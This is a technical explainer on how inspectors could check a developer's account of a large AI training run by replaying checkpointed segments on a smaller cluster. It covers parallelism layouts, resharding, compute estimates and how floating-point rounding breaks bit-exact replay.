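# Replaying parts of large AI training runs on smaller inspector clusters

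## What is a partial replay of a training run, and what does it check?

A partial replay tests a developer's account of how it trained an AI model. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and keeps the data and settings. Later, an inspector picks a stretch of the run, loads the copy saved at the start of that stretch, repeats the computation on separate chips, and compares the result with the copy saved at the end. A government could use this test to enforce rules on training data or on the amount of computation used to train a model, and rival states could use it to check each other's compliance with an agreement. Replaying the largest runs is difficult because their developers train on thousands of chips at once, an inspector will have far fewer, and the result of a training step depends slightly on how the chips divide the arithmetic.

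### One training step

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts in repeated steps. Each step begins with the forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of text through the model's layers to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). They then compute the loss, a single number that measures how far the predictions were from the actual text. In the backward pass, the chips go through the layers in reverse to compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change with each weight. Each sequence in the batch contributes its own gradient, so the chips add these together. Finally, the optimizer, a fixed rule, converts the summed gradient into a small change to each weight.

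Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, compress this into two equations:

$$g_i = \nabla_W L(f_{W_i}(X_i)), \qquad W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, \dots, g_i)$$

Here $W_i$ stands for the weights at step $i$, $X_i$ for the batch, $f$ for the model, $L$ for the loss, $g_i$ for the gradient and $u$ for the optimizer's rule. The rule takes the whole history of gradients because most optimizers keep information from earlier steps. Adam, a common choice for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square.

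To reproduce the next training step, an inspector needs the optimizer's variables, the current position in the data and the state of the random-number generator, as well as the weights. The generator matters because some training recipes zero out random parts of the computation. These four items make up the training state, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of it.

### Dividing the step among eight chips

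Large models have too many weights to fit in one chip's memory, and training on one chip would take far too long. Developers can split the work across chips in several ways. A small language model with eight layers, trained on eight chips with a batch of 32 text sequences per step, can illustrate them.

Under *data parallelism*, each of the eight chips holds the whole model and computes a gradient from four of the 32 sequences. The chips then combine their gradients with an all-reduce, an operation that adds up arrays of numbers from all the chips and returns the total to each. Every chip therefore makes the same update, and their copies of the model stay identical.

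Keeping eight full copies of the training state wastes memory. *Sharded data parallelism* divides the sequences in the same way, but each chip stores only an eighth of the weights, gradients and optimizer variables. The chips fetch a layer's missing weights from one another just before they need them, and each chip receives the summed gradient only for the eighth of the weights that it updates.

*Tensor parallelism* splits each layer across chips, so that each chip holds a slice of every large weight matrix and works on all 32 sequences. For some of these matrices, each chip computes only part of a sum, and the chips must add their parts together before the next operation can start.

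With *pipeline parallelism*, the first chip holds the first layer, the second chip holds the second layer, and so on. The batch goes through in smaller portions, called micro-batches, so the second chip can work on one while the first chip begins another. The chips pass layer outputs forward to the next chip and gradients back to the previous one.

*Context parallelism* helps with very long texts by splitting each sequence into eight stretches, one per chip. Most of a layer processes each token separately, but attention combines information from different tokens, which may be on different chips, so the chips have to exchange intermediate results and merge them.

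*Expert parallelism* applies only to mixture-of-experts models. A layer in such a model contains several subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. If a layer has eight experts, each chip can hold one. Tokens travel to the chips that hold their experts, and the outputs travel back. The model then adds up each token's outputs in proportions set by the router.

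Large runs combine these methods. Our eight chips could form two groups of four, with each group processing 16 sequences. Within a group, two chips would hold layers one to four and the other two would hold layers five to eight. The two chips that share a set of layers would each hold half of every matrix. This arrangement uses data, pipeline and tensor parallelism together, each of degree two. A run's layout is the full description of how the work is divided, down to the size of the micro-batches and the way each chip splits up its own sums.

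### The segment protocol

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how an inspector could use replay to check whether large training runs comply with rules. It adapts its core method from proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues devised so that a model's owner could prove they had trained it.

1. While training, the developer keeps a transcript: the settings (including random seeds), the data in the order of its use, and a checkpoint every $k$ steps.
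2. The developer gives the inspector hashes of the transcript. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the original changes, so the developer cannot quietly swap in another transcript afterwards.
3. Separately, firmware on the developer's chips takes a snapshot of the weights in memory at random moments and logs its hash. The developer has to produce a transcript that accounts for each snapshot the inspector asks about. This ties the paperwork to what the chips actually did.
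4. The inspector picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, $W_i$ and $W_{i+k}$.
5. Inside a small cluster that both sides trust, the developer supplies the real data and checkpoints. The cluster confirms that they match the hashes, trains from $W_i$ through the declared batches, and arrives at its own end state $W'_{i+k}$.
6. The segment passes if $\lVert W_{i+k} - W'_{i+k} \rVert_2 < \epsilon$, that is, if the distance between the two sets of weights is small enough.

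Hashes can be used for the last item only if the replay is exact to the bit, because two checkpoints that differ in the last digit of a single number have unrelated hashes. Shavit makes the tolerance $\epsilon$ depend on the length of the segment and on how noisy the reproduction is. Whether any such tolerance is safe is a separate question. The formula mentions only weights, but Shavit adds that with an optimizer like Adam the checkpoints should include the optimizer's state.

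The main reason to replay segments rather than the whole run is cost. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that routinely repeated whole runs would need to spend as much on computing for audits as all AI developers combined. Their own tests use as little as 1.3% of the original run's compute. Shavit thinks developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%, which seems right, and doubts that governments would gain much by insisting on the most stringent option. Replaying segments also limits the effect of hardware noise, which Shavit expected to make even two repetitions of the same updates gradually drift apart. If the inspector starts each segment from a recorded checkpoint, the noise can build up over only $k$ steps.

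Replaying only some segments can be enough because the developer does not know in advance which ones the inspector will choose. Suppose a developer has falsified 5% of the segments and the inspector replays 60 at random. The chance that at least one false segment is among them is $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 95%. Both papers assume what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a developer that will cheat only if it expects to go undetected, and these odds should deter such a developer. Random replays work much less well when the fraud is concentrated. If only one segment in a thousand is false, the same 60 replays miss it 94% of the time. A developer could exploit this by joining two unrelated runs so that only the segment at the join is false. Baker and colleagues conclude that inspectors need a test that takes little compute and can be applied to every segment, in addition to replaying a few.

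The inspector's cluster is also small partly because of cost. If the inspector replays a small share of the run, a cluster as large as the developer's would sit idle most of the time, and the inspector can usually work slowly. Secrecy matters too, because the cluster will hold the developer's weights, data and code, so Shavit wants it air-gapped (cut off from outside networks). Shavit also warns that it may be hard to maintain a cluster compatible with the developer's.

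### Two things a check needs

If the replay matches perfectly, the inspector knows that the declared work leads to the declared result, but there may be other ways to reach the same result. Choi and colleagues therefore require that, with high probability, a protocol passes an honest transcript and fails one that names the wrong dataset. Baker and colleagues call the corresponding properties of a declaration *faithfulness* and *uniqueness*. A declaration is faithful if running the declared work produces the claimed results. It is unique if nobody could, in practice, have produced a faithful declaration without doing that work.

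A replay can succeed even when the declared run is not how the model was really trained. In an example from Choi and colleagues, the developer declares that the run started at the final weights and took no steps, which leaves nothing to replay. Less trivially, a developer could synthesise data whose gradients push the weights in a chosen direction. It could also submit "training" code that overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data, a case described by Baker and colleagues. An inspector with a perfect copy of the developer's cluster would reproduce all of these to the last bit.

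The defences therefore have to come from something other than replay. Choi and colleagues propose deriving the random seed from the dataset and using it to set both the initial weights and the order of the data. The developer then has to choose the data before it knows the initial weights, so it cannot tailor one to the other. This does not carry over easily to reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data as it goes. Choi and colleagues also found that models briefly overfit to the data they saw most recently, which gives the inspector a test that takes little enough computation to run on every segment. Baker and colleagues add other constraints, including a tally of the developer's total computation, to limit how much it could use on a forgery, and a requirement that the training code have the form of the two equations above. Both papers describe their methods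 as heuristic and expect new attacks.

The two requirements, faithfulness and uniqueness, are related. An inspector who can reproduce a segment only roughly has to accept a range of end states, so a forger needs only to produce one within that range. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that requiring low-error replication, including of intermediate results, might make subtle tampering with the code infeasible. The layout affects faithfulness directly and uniqueness only through faithfulness, so what follows focuses on faithfulness.

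Neither Shavit nor Choi and colleagues say much about layout. The settings in Shavit's transcript are the hyperparameters, the random seed and the loss function. Choi and colleagues also allow for "possibly details of the software/hardware configuration". Baker and colleagues warn that an inspector may fail to replicate an entirely honest developer's work, because results can depend on the particular hardware and its random behaviour. They propose either controlling each source of variation or modelling it statistically. Modelling works only while the variation between honest runs is small compared with the traces that cheating leaves.

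### Where recomputation stands in 2026

In the 2026 proposals, recomputation usually follows a separate stage that captures evidence. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines network taps with recomputation to confirm that workloads ran as declared. The taps hash the traffic of the developer's machines. The inspector receives only the hashes and later challenges a random sample of them. Small audit clusters inside the developer's facility then recompute the sample. Cankaya suggests that these clusters could be as small as three server racks, since a few racks are easier to guard against leaks than a whole data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) places the tap on the link between the data centre and the outside world, and the developer must show on request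 that its declared workloads account for the hashed traffic. The plan in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040, also includes replaying tapped traffic.

Much of the practical work starts with inference, which means running a finished model, and leaves training for later. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, describes proving which model version is running as tractable with current methods, and lists assurance of training as a direction for future research. The engineering firm Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot recomputation system on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, using network taps and DiFR, a method for verifying inference.

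Training is harder to check than inference. To recompute a model's answer to a prompt, an inspector needs the prompt and the model's weights, which stay the same between requests. To recompute a training step, the inspector needs the training state left by the previous step, which may run to terabytes, and the original step may have used an entire cluster. Some researchers would rather avoid replaying training altogether. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* examines a cap on bandwidth inside a data centre that would prevent large training runs but still allow inference. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write that no technical building block for verifying training exists, and propose cryptographic proofs that would reveal nothing about a run except that a claim about it is true. Their statement slightly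 understates the work of Choi and colleagues, who tested their methods on real training runs. But those tests used GPT-2 and members of the Pythia family, with a billion parameters or fewer in the main experiments, and frontier runs are much larger.

### Determinism and layout invariance

Cankaya lists what an exact recomputation of either inference or training has to take into account: the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, the batch size at each forward pass, and the "parallelism topology", which is a large part of the layout. The developer must also avoid arithmetic in which the order of additions depends on which part of the chip finishes first. Cankaya argues that the inspector then needs only enough information to add the numbers in the original order, not identical hardware. The parallelism topology is the one item on the list that a small inspector cluster cannot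 simply copy.

A training program has *run-to-run determinism* if it produces identical bits whenever someone repeats it on the same hardware with the same layout. It has *layout invariance* if it produces identical bits whatever the layout. The "deterministic modes" of training software mostly provide run-to-run determinism but don't guarantee layout invariance. They typically rule out operations that add numbers in an unpredictable order, and fix the choice of algorithm where the software would otherwise pick whichever ran fastest.

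Agreement between different types of chip is a separate property. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* reports exact replication of training across three Nvidia GPU types, for models of up to 117 million parameters. The trainer uses higher precision than the target, rounds after intermediate computations, and shares some of the rounding decisions with the checker.

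A replay can be deterministic without being layout-invariant, which matters when an inspector has fewer chips than the developer. In the earlier eight-chip example, each chip adds up the gradients of four sequences under data parallelism, and the all-reduce then adds the eight subtotals. An inspector with two chips might give each one 16 sequences and add two subtotals. Both sums have the same 32 terms, but the terms are grouped differently, and since computers round after each addition, the totals can differ in their last digits. With deterministic mode on, the inspector could replay the segment ten times and get ten identical checkpoints, none of which matches the developer's bit for bit, even though the developer told the truth.

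## How small can the inspector cluster be?

The inspector cluster needs enough storage for the training state and enough speed to replay the chosen segments in a reasonable time. The state doesn't all have to fit in the chips' own memory, because ordinary server memory and disks can hold the rest. One chip could in principle replay a training step of a very large model, but it would take more than a day.

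### Memory and time for a 400-billion-parameter model

Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters (weights), trains on 16 million tokens per step, and is dense, meaning that every token passes through all the parameters. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (Mehta, 2026) uses a common convention of 16 bytes of memory per parameter when training with the Adam optimizer. Two bytes hold a 16-bit copy of the weight for the forward and backward passes, two hold its gradient, four hold a more precise 32-bit copy that the optimizer updates, and eight hold Adam's two running averages.

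For 400 billion parameters this comes to 6.4 terabytes (TB). An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so the inspector would need 80 of them, plus more memory for activations, the intermediate results that the chips keep from the forward pass for the backward pass. The developer can save a smaller checkpoint of 12 bytes per parameter, or 4.8 TB, because the next step computes its own gradients and a chip can recreate the 16-bit weights by rounding the 32-bit ones.

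The usual estimate for the arithmetic is six operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. One step therefore takes

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.6 \times 10^{7}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations.}$$

If each chip sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, about 40% of an H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic, then 16,384 chips finish the step in about 6 seconds and 128 chips finish it in about 12.5 minutes. On the 16,384 chips, a run over 15 trillion tokens would take 64 days. That is in line with real runs. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) puts the training of Meta's Llama 3 at up to 16,000 H100 chips for about three months.

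Earlier, the inspector replayed 60 random segments. If each has 100 steps, they make up about 0.6% of this run, and 128 chips need 52 days to replay them. Shorter segments would reduce the work, but the developer would have to save more checkpoints. Even one checkpoint every 100 steps comes to about 9,400 over the run, or 45 petabytes. That is a lot of data, but a large company could store it. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a storage system at ByteDance that holds hundreds of petabytes, and the company keeps all its checkpoint files for traceability.

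A cluster of 128 chips could also divide the model in the same way as a large training run. Lu and colleagues analysed a layout for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 8,192 chips. The layout has 64 copies of the model, each on 128 chips. Each copy is divided into 16 pipeline stages, and the eight chips in a stage split each of its layers by tensor parallelism. An inspector with 128 chips could divide one copy in exactly this way and process the 64 copies' shares of the batch one after another. In the 400-billion-parameter example, each chip would hold 50 GB of weights, gradients and optimizer variables, leaving 30 GB for activations.

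### Trading chips for time

Processing the shares one after another is a form of *gradient accumulation*. The chips run the forward and backward passes on one micro-batch, add its gradient to a running total, discard its activations and start on the next. The optimizer updates the weights once, after the last micro-batch, so the update still uses all 16 million tokens.

This saves a lot of memory. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of the tensor (array of numbers) that passes from one layer to the next as $B \times T \times d \times s$, where $B$ is the number of sequences, $T$ the number of tokens in each, $d$ the number of numbers per token and $s$ the number of bytes per number. In a model with 126 layers, like the largest Llama 3, and 16,384 two-byte numbers per token, the tensors between layers would fill 66 TB for the whole batch, ten times as much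 as everything else. For a single sequence of 8,192 tokens, they would fill 34 GB, spread over the whole cluster.

Each layer also produces many results of its own, which the chips can discard and compute again during the backward pass. This *activation recomputation* adds at most about one extra forward pass, which raises the count from six operations to eight and the time per step on 128 chips from 12.5 minutes to about 17. Developers often recompute only some of the results. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on the Chinese company's language models, describes software that lets engineers mark individual tensors and then finds the smallest set of operations that recreates each one.

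The inspector should not need to copy the developer's choices about recomputation. If the operations are deterministic, recomputing a value gives the same bits as storing it. Gradient accumulation can change the bits, because it replaces additions across chips with additions over time, possibly in a different order.

The inspector can also *offload* data, which in Mehta's scheme means keeping them off the chips, in the server's ordinary memory (host memory) or on disk, until a chip needs them. The optimizer's variables suit this well because the chips use them only once per step. InfoQ (2025) reports that the cluster used for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 2 TB of host memory in each eight-chip server (node). Four such nodes could hold the entire 6.4 TB in host memory, while a single node would also need disks.

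| Chips | Where most of the 6.4 TB sits | One step | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | Chip memory | 6 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 128 | Chip memory | 12.5 minutes | 21 hours |
| 32 (four nodes) | Host memory | 50 minutes | 3.5 days |
| 8 (one node) | Disk | 3 hours 20 minutes | 2 weeks |
| 1 | Disk | 27 hours | 16 weeks |

These times cover only the arithmetic and assume the same speed per chip throughout. Recomputation can lengthen them by up to a third, and kernels (the low-level programs that carry out operations on a chip) can be slower if they guarantee reproducible results. Offloading adds relatively little time. If a node's disks transfer 10 GB per second, reading 4.8 TB of weights and optimizer variables and writing them back takes 16 minutes, compared with 3 hours 20 minutes for the step. The inspector also has to bring the weights onto the chips for each pass, so it should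 run many sequences through a layer before fetching the next layer's weights.

Chip memory then holds only roughly one layer at a time, plus the activations in use. In this example, a layer's 16-bit weights are 6.3 GB, which fits easily on one chip. Memory requirements therefore set the minimum total storage, but the number of chips depends mostly on how long the inspector can wait.

Mixture-of-experts models need more memory for the same amount of arithmetic, because the inspector has to store all the experts even though each token uses only a few. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active per token. Training used a variant of Muon, which keeps one running average per weight instead of Adam's two, so about 12 bytes per parameter should be enough, or 12 TB in total. Holding that much takes 150 chips with 80 GB each. But those chips could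 do the arithmetic for 16 million tokens in about 50 seconds, compared with 11 minutes for the dense model.

Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to LMSYS (2026). At 12 bytes each, they would take up about 34 TB and fill 420 chips of 80 GB. A rack of 72 newer Nvidia GB300 chips has about 20 TB of chip memory, so the three racks that Cankaya suggests for an audit cluster could hold all 34 TB and leave ample room for activations.

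Muon restricts how the inspector can divide the work. Adam updates each weight using only that weight's gradient and running averages, so the inspector can split the optimizer's variables among its chips at any point. Muon's update mixes all the entries of a weight matrix, so the chip that performs it needs the matrix's full gradient. DeepSeek's engineers, who use Muon for most of DeepSeek-V4, therefore assign whole matrices to chips.

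Outsiders can rarely compare such estimates with a complete published layout. Avesani and colleagues point out that technical reports often omit the parallelization strategy or describe it inconsistently. *DeepSeek-V4* explains how its developers adapted pipeline, expert, context and sharded data parallelism to the model. The Kimi K2 team, according to InfoQ, designed a layout that could run on different multiples of a fixed number of nodes. An inspector replaying such a run would have to ask how many nodes each segment used.

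### Loading the checkpoint into a smaller cluster

The developer's chips save a checkpoint in many pieces, whose shapes depend on the original layout. The inspector has to *reshard* the checkpoint, which means dividing the same training state into different pieces. Developers do this routinely. Over six months on ByteDance's platform, Wan and colleagues counted 1,870 cases of resharding to resume pre-training, and almost 33,000 for a later training stage or an evaluation.

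Resharding is easiest if the checkpoint describes each piece by its place in the whole model. Suppose eight chips have saved a matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns in slices of 512 rows. For the second slice, the checkpoint records the matrix's name, the starting position (512, 0), the size (512, 4,096), and the location of the bytes in a file. An inspector with two chips needs slices of 2,048 rows. Wan and colleagues' system, ByteCheckpoint, would load them as follows:

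1. The process that runs each chip reads one metadata file, which lists all the saved pieces.
2. It looks up the pieces that overlap with the slice it needs. The first inspector chip needs rows 0 to 2,047, which are in the first four pieces.
3. A coordinating process collects these plans, removes duplicate reads and sends each process its final plan.
4. The processes read the bytes, put them in place and wait until all of them have finished.

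PyTorch Distributed Checkpoint, part of a widely used open-source training library, also reshards while loading, and ByteCheckpoint follows its way of describing tensors. The two handle irregular pieces differently. Sharded data parallelism often joins several tensors into one long list and cuts the list into equal parts, so a piece can begin in the middle of a row. PyTorch's software avoids saving such pieces by first gathering the complete tensors, which takes extra communication. ByteCheckpoint instead records each irregular piece as several rectangular ones.

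*Universal Checkpointing* (Lian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) first converts the checkpoint into a common format. For each parameter tensor, the software collects the fragments from all the files, joins them, removes any padding, and writes the 32-bit weights and Adam's two running averages to three separate files. It then works out which part of each tensor each new chip needs and loads it. In the paper's tests, conversion and loading together took 1.14 to 1.37 times as long as loading an ordinary checkpoint.

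Copying, cutting and joining numbers does not change their bits, so the inspector can start from exactly the state the developer saved. The differences begin with the first sum the chips compute in the new layout. The developer should hash the complete tensors in a fixed order, without padding, as well as or instead of the files, so that the hashes match however the inspector cuts the tensors.

There are a few exceptions. Lian and colleagues' software can average parameters that different chips have updated independently. Averaging loses information about the individual copies, so an inspector would need to keep them separate. Their format also allows a run to resume in a different 16-bit number format, but an inspector should keep the original one.

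The inspector should also take each batch of data from the developer's record instead of letting the training software assemble new ones. ByteDance's software, for example, keeps a buffer of text samples waiting to enter a batch. If the number of data-parallel groups stays the same, the software can copy each buffer to its new place and resume the run exactly, bit for bit. If that number changes, the software splits or merges the buffers so that it neither skips nor repeats a sample, but each step may not receive the same samples as in the original run. The inspector also needs the state of every random-number generator. If eight chips each used their own generator, an inspector with two chips needs all eight states and must use each one for the share of the work that its original chip did.

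Lian and colleagues tested whether training continues normally after resharding. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on eight chips, converted the checkpoint from step 100, and resumed in ten other layouts on one to four chips. The loss curves stayed close to the original for the next 100 steps. They describe the differences as within 0.02 and attribute them to the order of additions, but their table shows a gap of 0.08 at step 180.

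The losses at step 101, just after the chips loaded the weights, already differ from the original by 0.013 to 0.038. Rounding should have a much smaller effect on a loss averaged over about half a million tokens, so the data or the random numbers may have differed as well. Curves this close are good enough for a developer who wants to continue a run, but an inspector could not use them to tell an honest record from a slightly false one.

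### Checking that the new division computes the same function

The inspector also needs to know that its re-divided program does the same mathematics as the original. Lu and colleagues found between 25 and 28 bugs specific to parallelization in each of three training systems, Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed and nnScaler. Such bugs often do not crash the program. If the inspector's program omits one all-reduce, for example, training may appear normal but produce the wrong weights, and the mismatch could be mistaken for evidence against an honest developer.

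Mehta sets out two conditions for a valid division. *Gradient integrity* requires that the gradient for step $t$ equal the average over the whole batch:

$$G_t = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{j=1}^{B} \nabla_{\Theta} L(x_j, \Theta_t)$$

Here $\Theta_t$ is the weights, $x_j$ is a training sample and $B$ is the number of samples in the batch. The program has to count each sample exactly once and divide by the size of the full batch. An inspector who changes the micro-batches can easily get this wrong. If one micro-batch has 1,000 tokens and another has 3,000, averaging their two averages gives each token in the smaller micro-batch three times as much influence as a token in the larger one.

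*State consistency* requires that whenever chips use or exchange part of the training state, their copies agree and have the same number format. A chip breaks this condition if it keeps using old weights after an update. Mehta proves that the two conditions are together necessary and sufficient for a division to match training on a single device. The proof assumes that the operations are deterministic, all chips start from the same state, and every chip finishes a step before any chip begins the next.

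The proof also yields rules for combining methods. With tensor and data parallelism, for instance, the chips that share a layer must finish exchanging their partial results before the copies of the model combine gradients. With pipeline parallelism, only chips that hold the same stage should combine gradients. Mehta's framework does not yet cover expert or context parallelism, and two runs count as equivalent under it even if their results differ because numbers were added in a different order.

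Conditions like these define what the inspector should look for, but a real program contains thousands of operations. Mehta suggests running the same batch on one device and on many, and requiring the gradients to differ by less than one part in 100,000. He reports no experiments to support this threshold. Lu and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unreliable because ordinary rounding can hide a bug or be mistaken for one, so they built TrainVerify to check the program symbolically.

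TrainVerify starts from two graphs of a training step, both covering the forward and backward passes. One graph represents the model as its developers would write it for a single device, and the other represents the divided version. A record of how the program split each tensor links the two. TrainVerify replaces the numbers with symbols that stand for any real number, and uses an automated solver to prove that the pieces of each tensor always combine into the original. Depending on the tensor, combining the pieces may mean joining them, adding them or confirming that they are identical.

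A direct proof for billions of numbers would be impossible in practice, so Lu and colleagues divide the graph into stages and prove each one separately. They also shrink the tensors. They show that a proof for suitably small matrices extends to large ones, since every entry of a matrix product follows the same formula.

On one server with a 32-core processor, TrainVerify took 8 hours to verify the 8,192-chip layout for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 9 hours to verify a 2,048-chip layout for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. Lu and colleagues also recreated 14 real bugs in a smaller layout, and TrainVerify detected every one within a minute. Verification takes little enough computing for an inspector to check each layout it plans to use.

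The inspector should also check the developer's layout. If the original program contained a silent bug, a correct replay would not match the original run, even if the developer reported that run honestly. The inspector would then have to reproduce the bug.

Developers sometimes also let the layout change the mathematics on purpose. When training mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, they often limit each token to experts on a subset of nodes to reduce communication. TrainVerify leaves this restriction out of its comparison, so its proof does not cover the restricted routing. A replay on fewer nodes would still have to group the experts as the original nodes did, or some tokens could go to different experts.

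TrainVerify also has practical limits. It works with nnScaler, and Lu and colleagues say that it does not apply directly to Megatron-LM, where engineers write the code that divides the model across GPUs by hand. It assumes that the kernels and communication libraries work correctly. An inspector who uses different software from the developer would also have to check that both versions define the same model. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) addresses this problem with related methods.

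Even a complete proof of this kind would not guarantee matching bits, because it is about real numbers, and chips round their sums. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. TrainVerify would correctly treat both calculations as the same sum.

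## Why does changing the number of chips change the result?

During training, chips do most additions in 32-bit floating point, a format that keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can hold every whole number up to $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, but only the even ones from there to $2^{25}$. When a sum falls between two numbers the format can hold, the chip rounds to the nearer one, or, if the sum is exactly halfway, to the one whose last binary digit is zero.

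Suppose four ranks (numbered worker processes, usually one per chip) have computed gradients of $2^{24}$, 1, 1 and 1 for the same weight. The total depends on how they add them:

- One after another: $2^{24} + 1$ is 16,777,217, halfway between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, and it rounds down. The same thing happens twice more, so the total is 16,777,216.
- In pairs: $2^{24} + 1$ again rounds to 16,777,216, but $1 + 1$ is exactly 2, so the total is 16,777,218.
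- Exactly, with one rounding at the end: the true sum is 16,777,219, which rounds up to 16,777,220.

Floating-point addition is commutative but not associative. Swapping two numbers doesn't change their sum, but $(a+b)+c$ can differ from $a+(b+c)$. Each individual addition is accurate to within a fixed relative limit. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao et al., 2026) writes the computed result of $a+b$ as $(a+b)(1+\delta)$, where $|\delta|$ is no larger than that limit. The limit is about 6 parts in 100 million for 32-bit numbers and 0.4% for BF16, a 16-bit format with eight significant bits that is common in training.

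A new layout can change a sum in two ways, which *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) calls grouping and representation. Grouping is which terms go into each subtotal and the order in which the chips add the subtotals. Representation is the number format in which a chip stores a subtotal before passing it on. An inspector has to match the original run's grouping and representation.

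### The sums that each kind of parallelism splits

Tensor parallelism divides matrix products. If a layer multiplies its input $X$ by a weight matrix $W$ with $K$ rows and $N$ columns, each number in the output is a sum of $K$ products:

$$Y_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} X_{ik} W_{kj}$$

Developers can split $W$ by columns or by rows. If eight chips each take an eighth of the columns, each chip computes an eighth of the outputs and does the sums for those outputs in full. The chips then only have to put their outputs side by side. If they each take an eighth of the rows, each chip computes an eighth of every sum, and an all-reduce adds the eight subtotals. Training software usually alternates the two, because the outputs of a column-split layer are already on the chips that need them as inputs to a row-split layer, so the pair needs only one exchange.

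Zhu and colleagues explain that in the row-split layers, each chip rounds its subtotal to BF16 before the all-reduce. This rounding can matter more than the order of addition. For example, BF16 cannot represent 257. A chip that adds 256, 1 and 1 in 32-bit arithmetic and rounds once gets 258. If one chip adds 256 and 1 while another holds the remaining 1, the first chip's subtotal rounds to 256, and the total then rounds to 256 too.

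Column-split layers avoid splitting sums across chips only in the forward pass. The backward pass also needs the gradient for the layer's input, which is a sum over the columns of $W$, and those columns are on different chips. Developers can avoid splitting this sum by dividing the backward product along its own outputs. Rhyner and colleagues did so in one of their experiments, where four-way tensor parallelism split no sums across chips. This requires more communication, since each chip needs all the inputs to the sums it computes.

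Data parallelism splits the sum that produces each weight's gradient. That sum has one term for every token in the batch, or 16 million terms in the earlier 400-billion-parameter example. A kernel first adds up the terms within each micro-batch, then each rank adds its micro-batch sums to a running total, and finally the ranks combine their totals. Changing the number of data-parallel copies or the size of the micro-batches changes which terms are added together at each stage. For example, an inspector who uses gradient accumulation to work through 64 copies' shares adds every micro-batch sum to one running total instead of combining 64 separate totals.

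Rhyner and colleagues separated the effect of changing the layout from the effect of saving and reloading. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B-Base, for 200 steps in ordinary 4-bit arithmetic, saving a checkpoint every 40 steps. When they resumed from each checkpoint on the same single chip, every loss matched an uninterrupted run to the last bit. When they moved the run to four data-parallel chips after the first 40 steps, the losses diverged at step 41.

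Context parallelism splits the sums inside attention. For each token, attention computes a score $x_j$ for every earlier token $j$ (and for the token itself), and uses the scores to average the tokens' value vectors $v_j$:

$$o = \frac{\sum_j e^{x_j - c}\, v_j}{\sum_j e^{x_j - c}}$$

The offset $c$ cancels out mathematically. Software normally sets it to the largest score so that the exponentials do not become too large for the number format. Under ring attention, the most common form of context parallelism, each chip keeps its own tokens' queries and uses them to compute scores as chunks of the other tokens' keys and values travel around a ring of chips. The largest score is not available in advance, so the chip uses the largest so far. Whenever a new chunk produces a larger one, the chip multiplies its running sums by $e^{c_{\text{old}} - c_{\text{new}}}$ and rounds the results. Changing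 the number of chunks therefore changes both the subtotals and the rescalings.

The backward pass adds gradients over both queries and keys, so the exact bits of its output depend on how the chips divide the queries and keys and on the order of the ring. Context parallelism also splits the sums for the weight gradients, as data parallelism does, because each chip processes only some of the tokens. An alternative called Ulysses rearranges the data before attention so that each chip has whole sequences for some of the attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation), which avoids splitting the sums over keys.

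### Expert outputs and routing flips

Suppose a mixture-of-experts model sends a token to experts A, B, C and D and then adds up their outputs. If one chip holds all four experts, it can add the outputs in 32-bit arithmetic and round once. If A and B are on one chip and C and D on another, each chip typically adds its own pair, rounds the subtotal to BF16 and sends it. With one expert on each of four chips, there are four roundings. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, and found that with two to eight chips, rounding on each chip produced 1.25 to 1.44 times the average error of rounding once.

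Moving an expert from one chip to another can also change the result, because it changes which outputs share a subtotal. Some software moves experts during a run to balance the load. With version 2 of DeepEP, a library for this kind of communication, the number of chips per server also affects the bits, because the library adds outputs within each server before sending them to other servers.

Mixture-of-experts routing can also turn a rounding difference into a much larger one. The router scores all the experts for each token and picks, say, the top eight. If the eighth and ninth scores are nearly equal, a change in the last digit can swap them. The token then passes through an expert with different weights, which changes its output by far more than a rounding error. In the backward pass, the token contributes to the new expert's gradient instead of the old one's.

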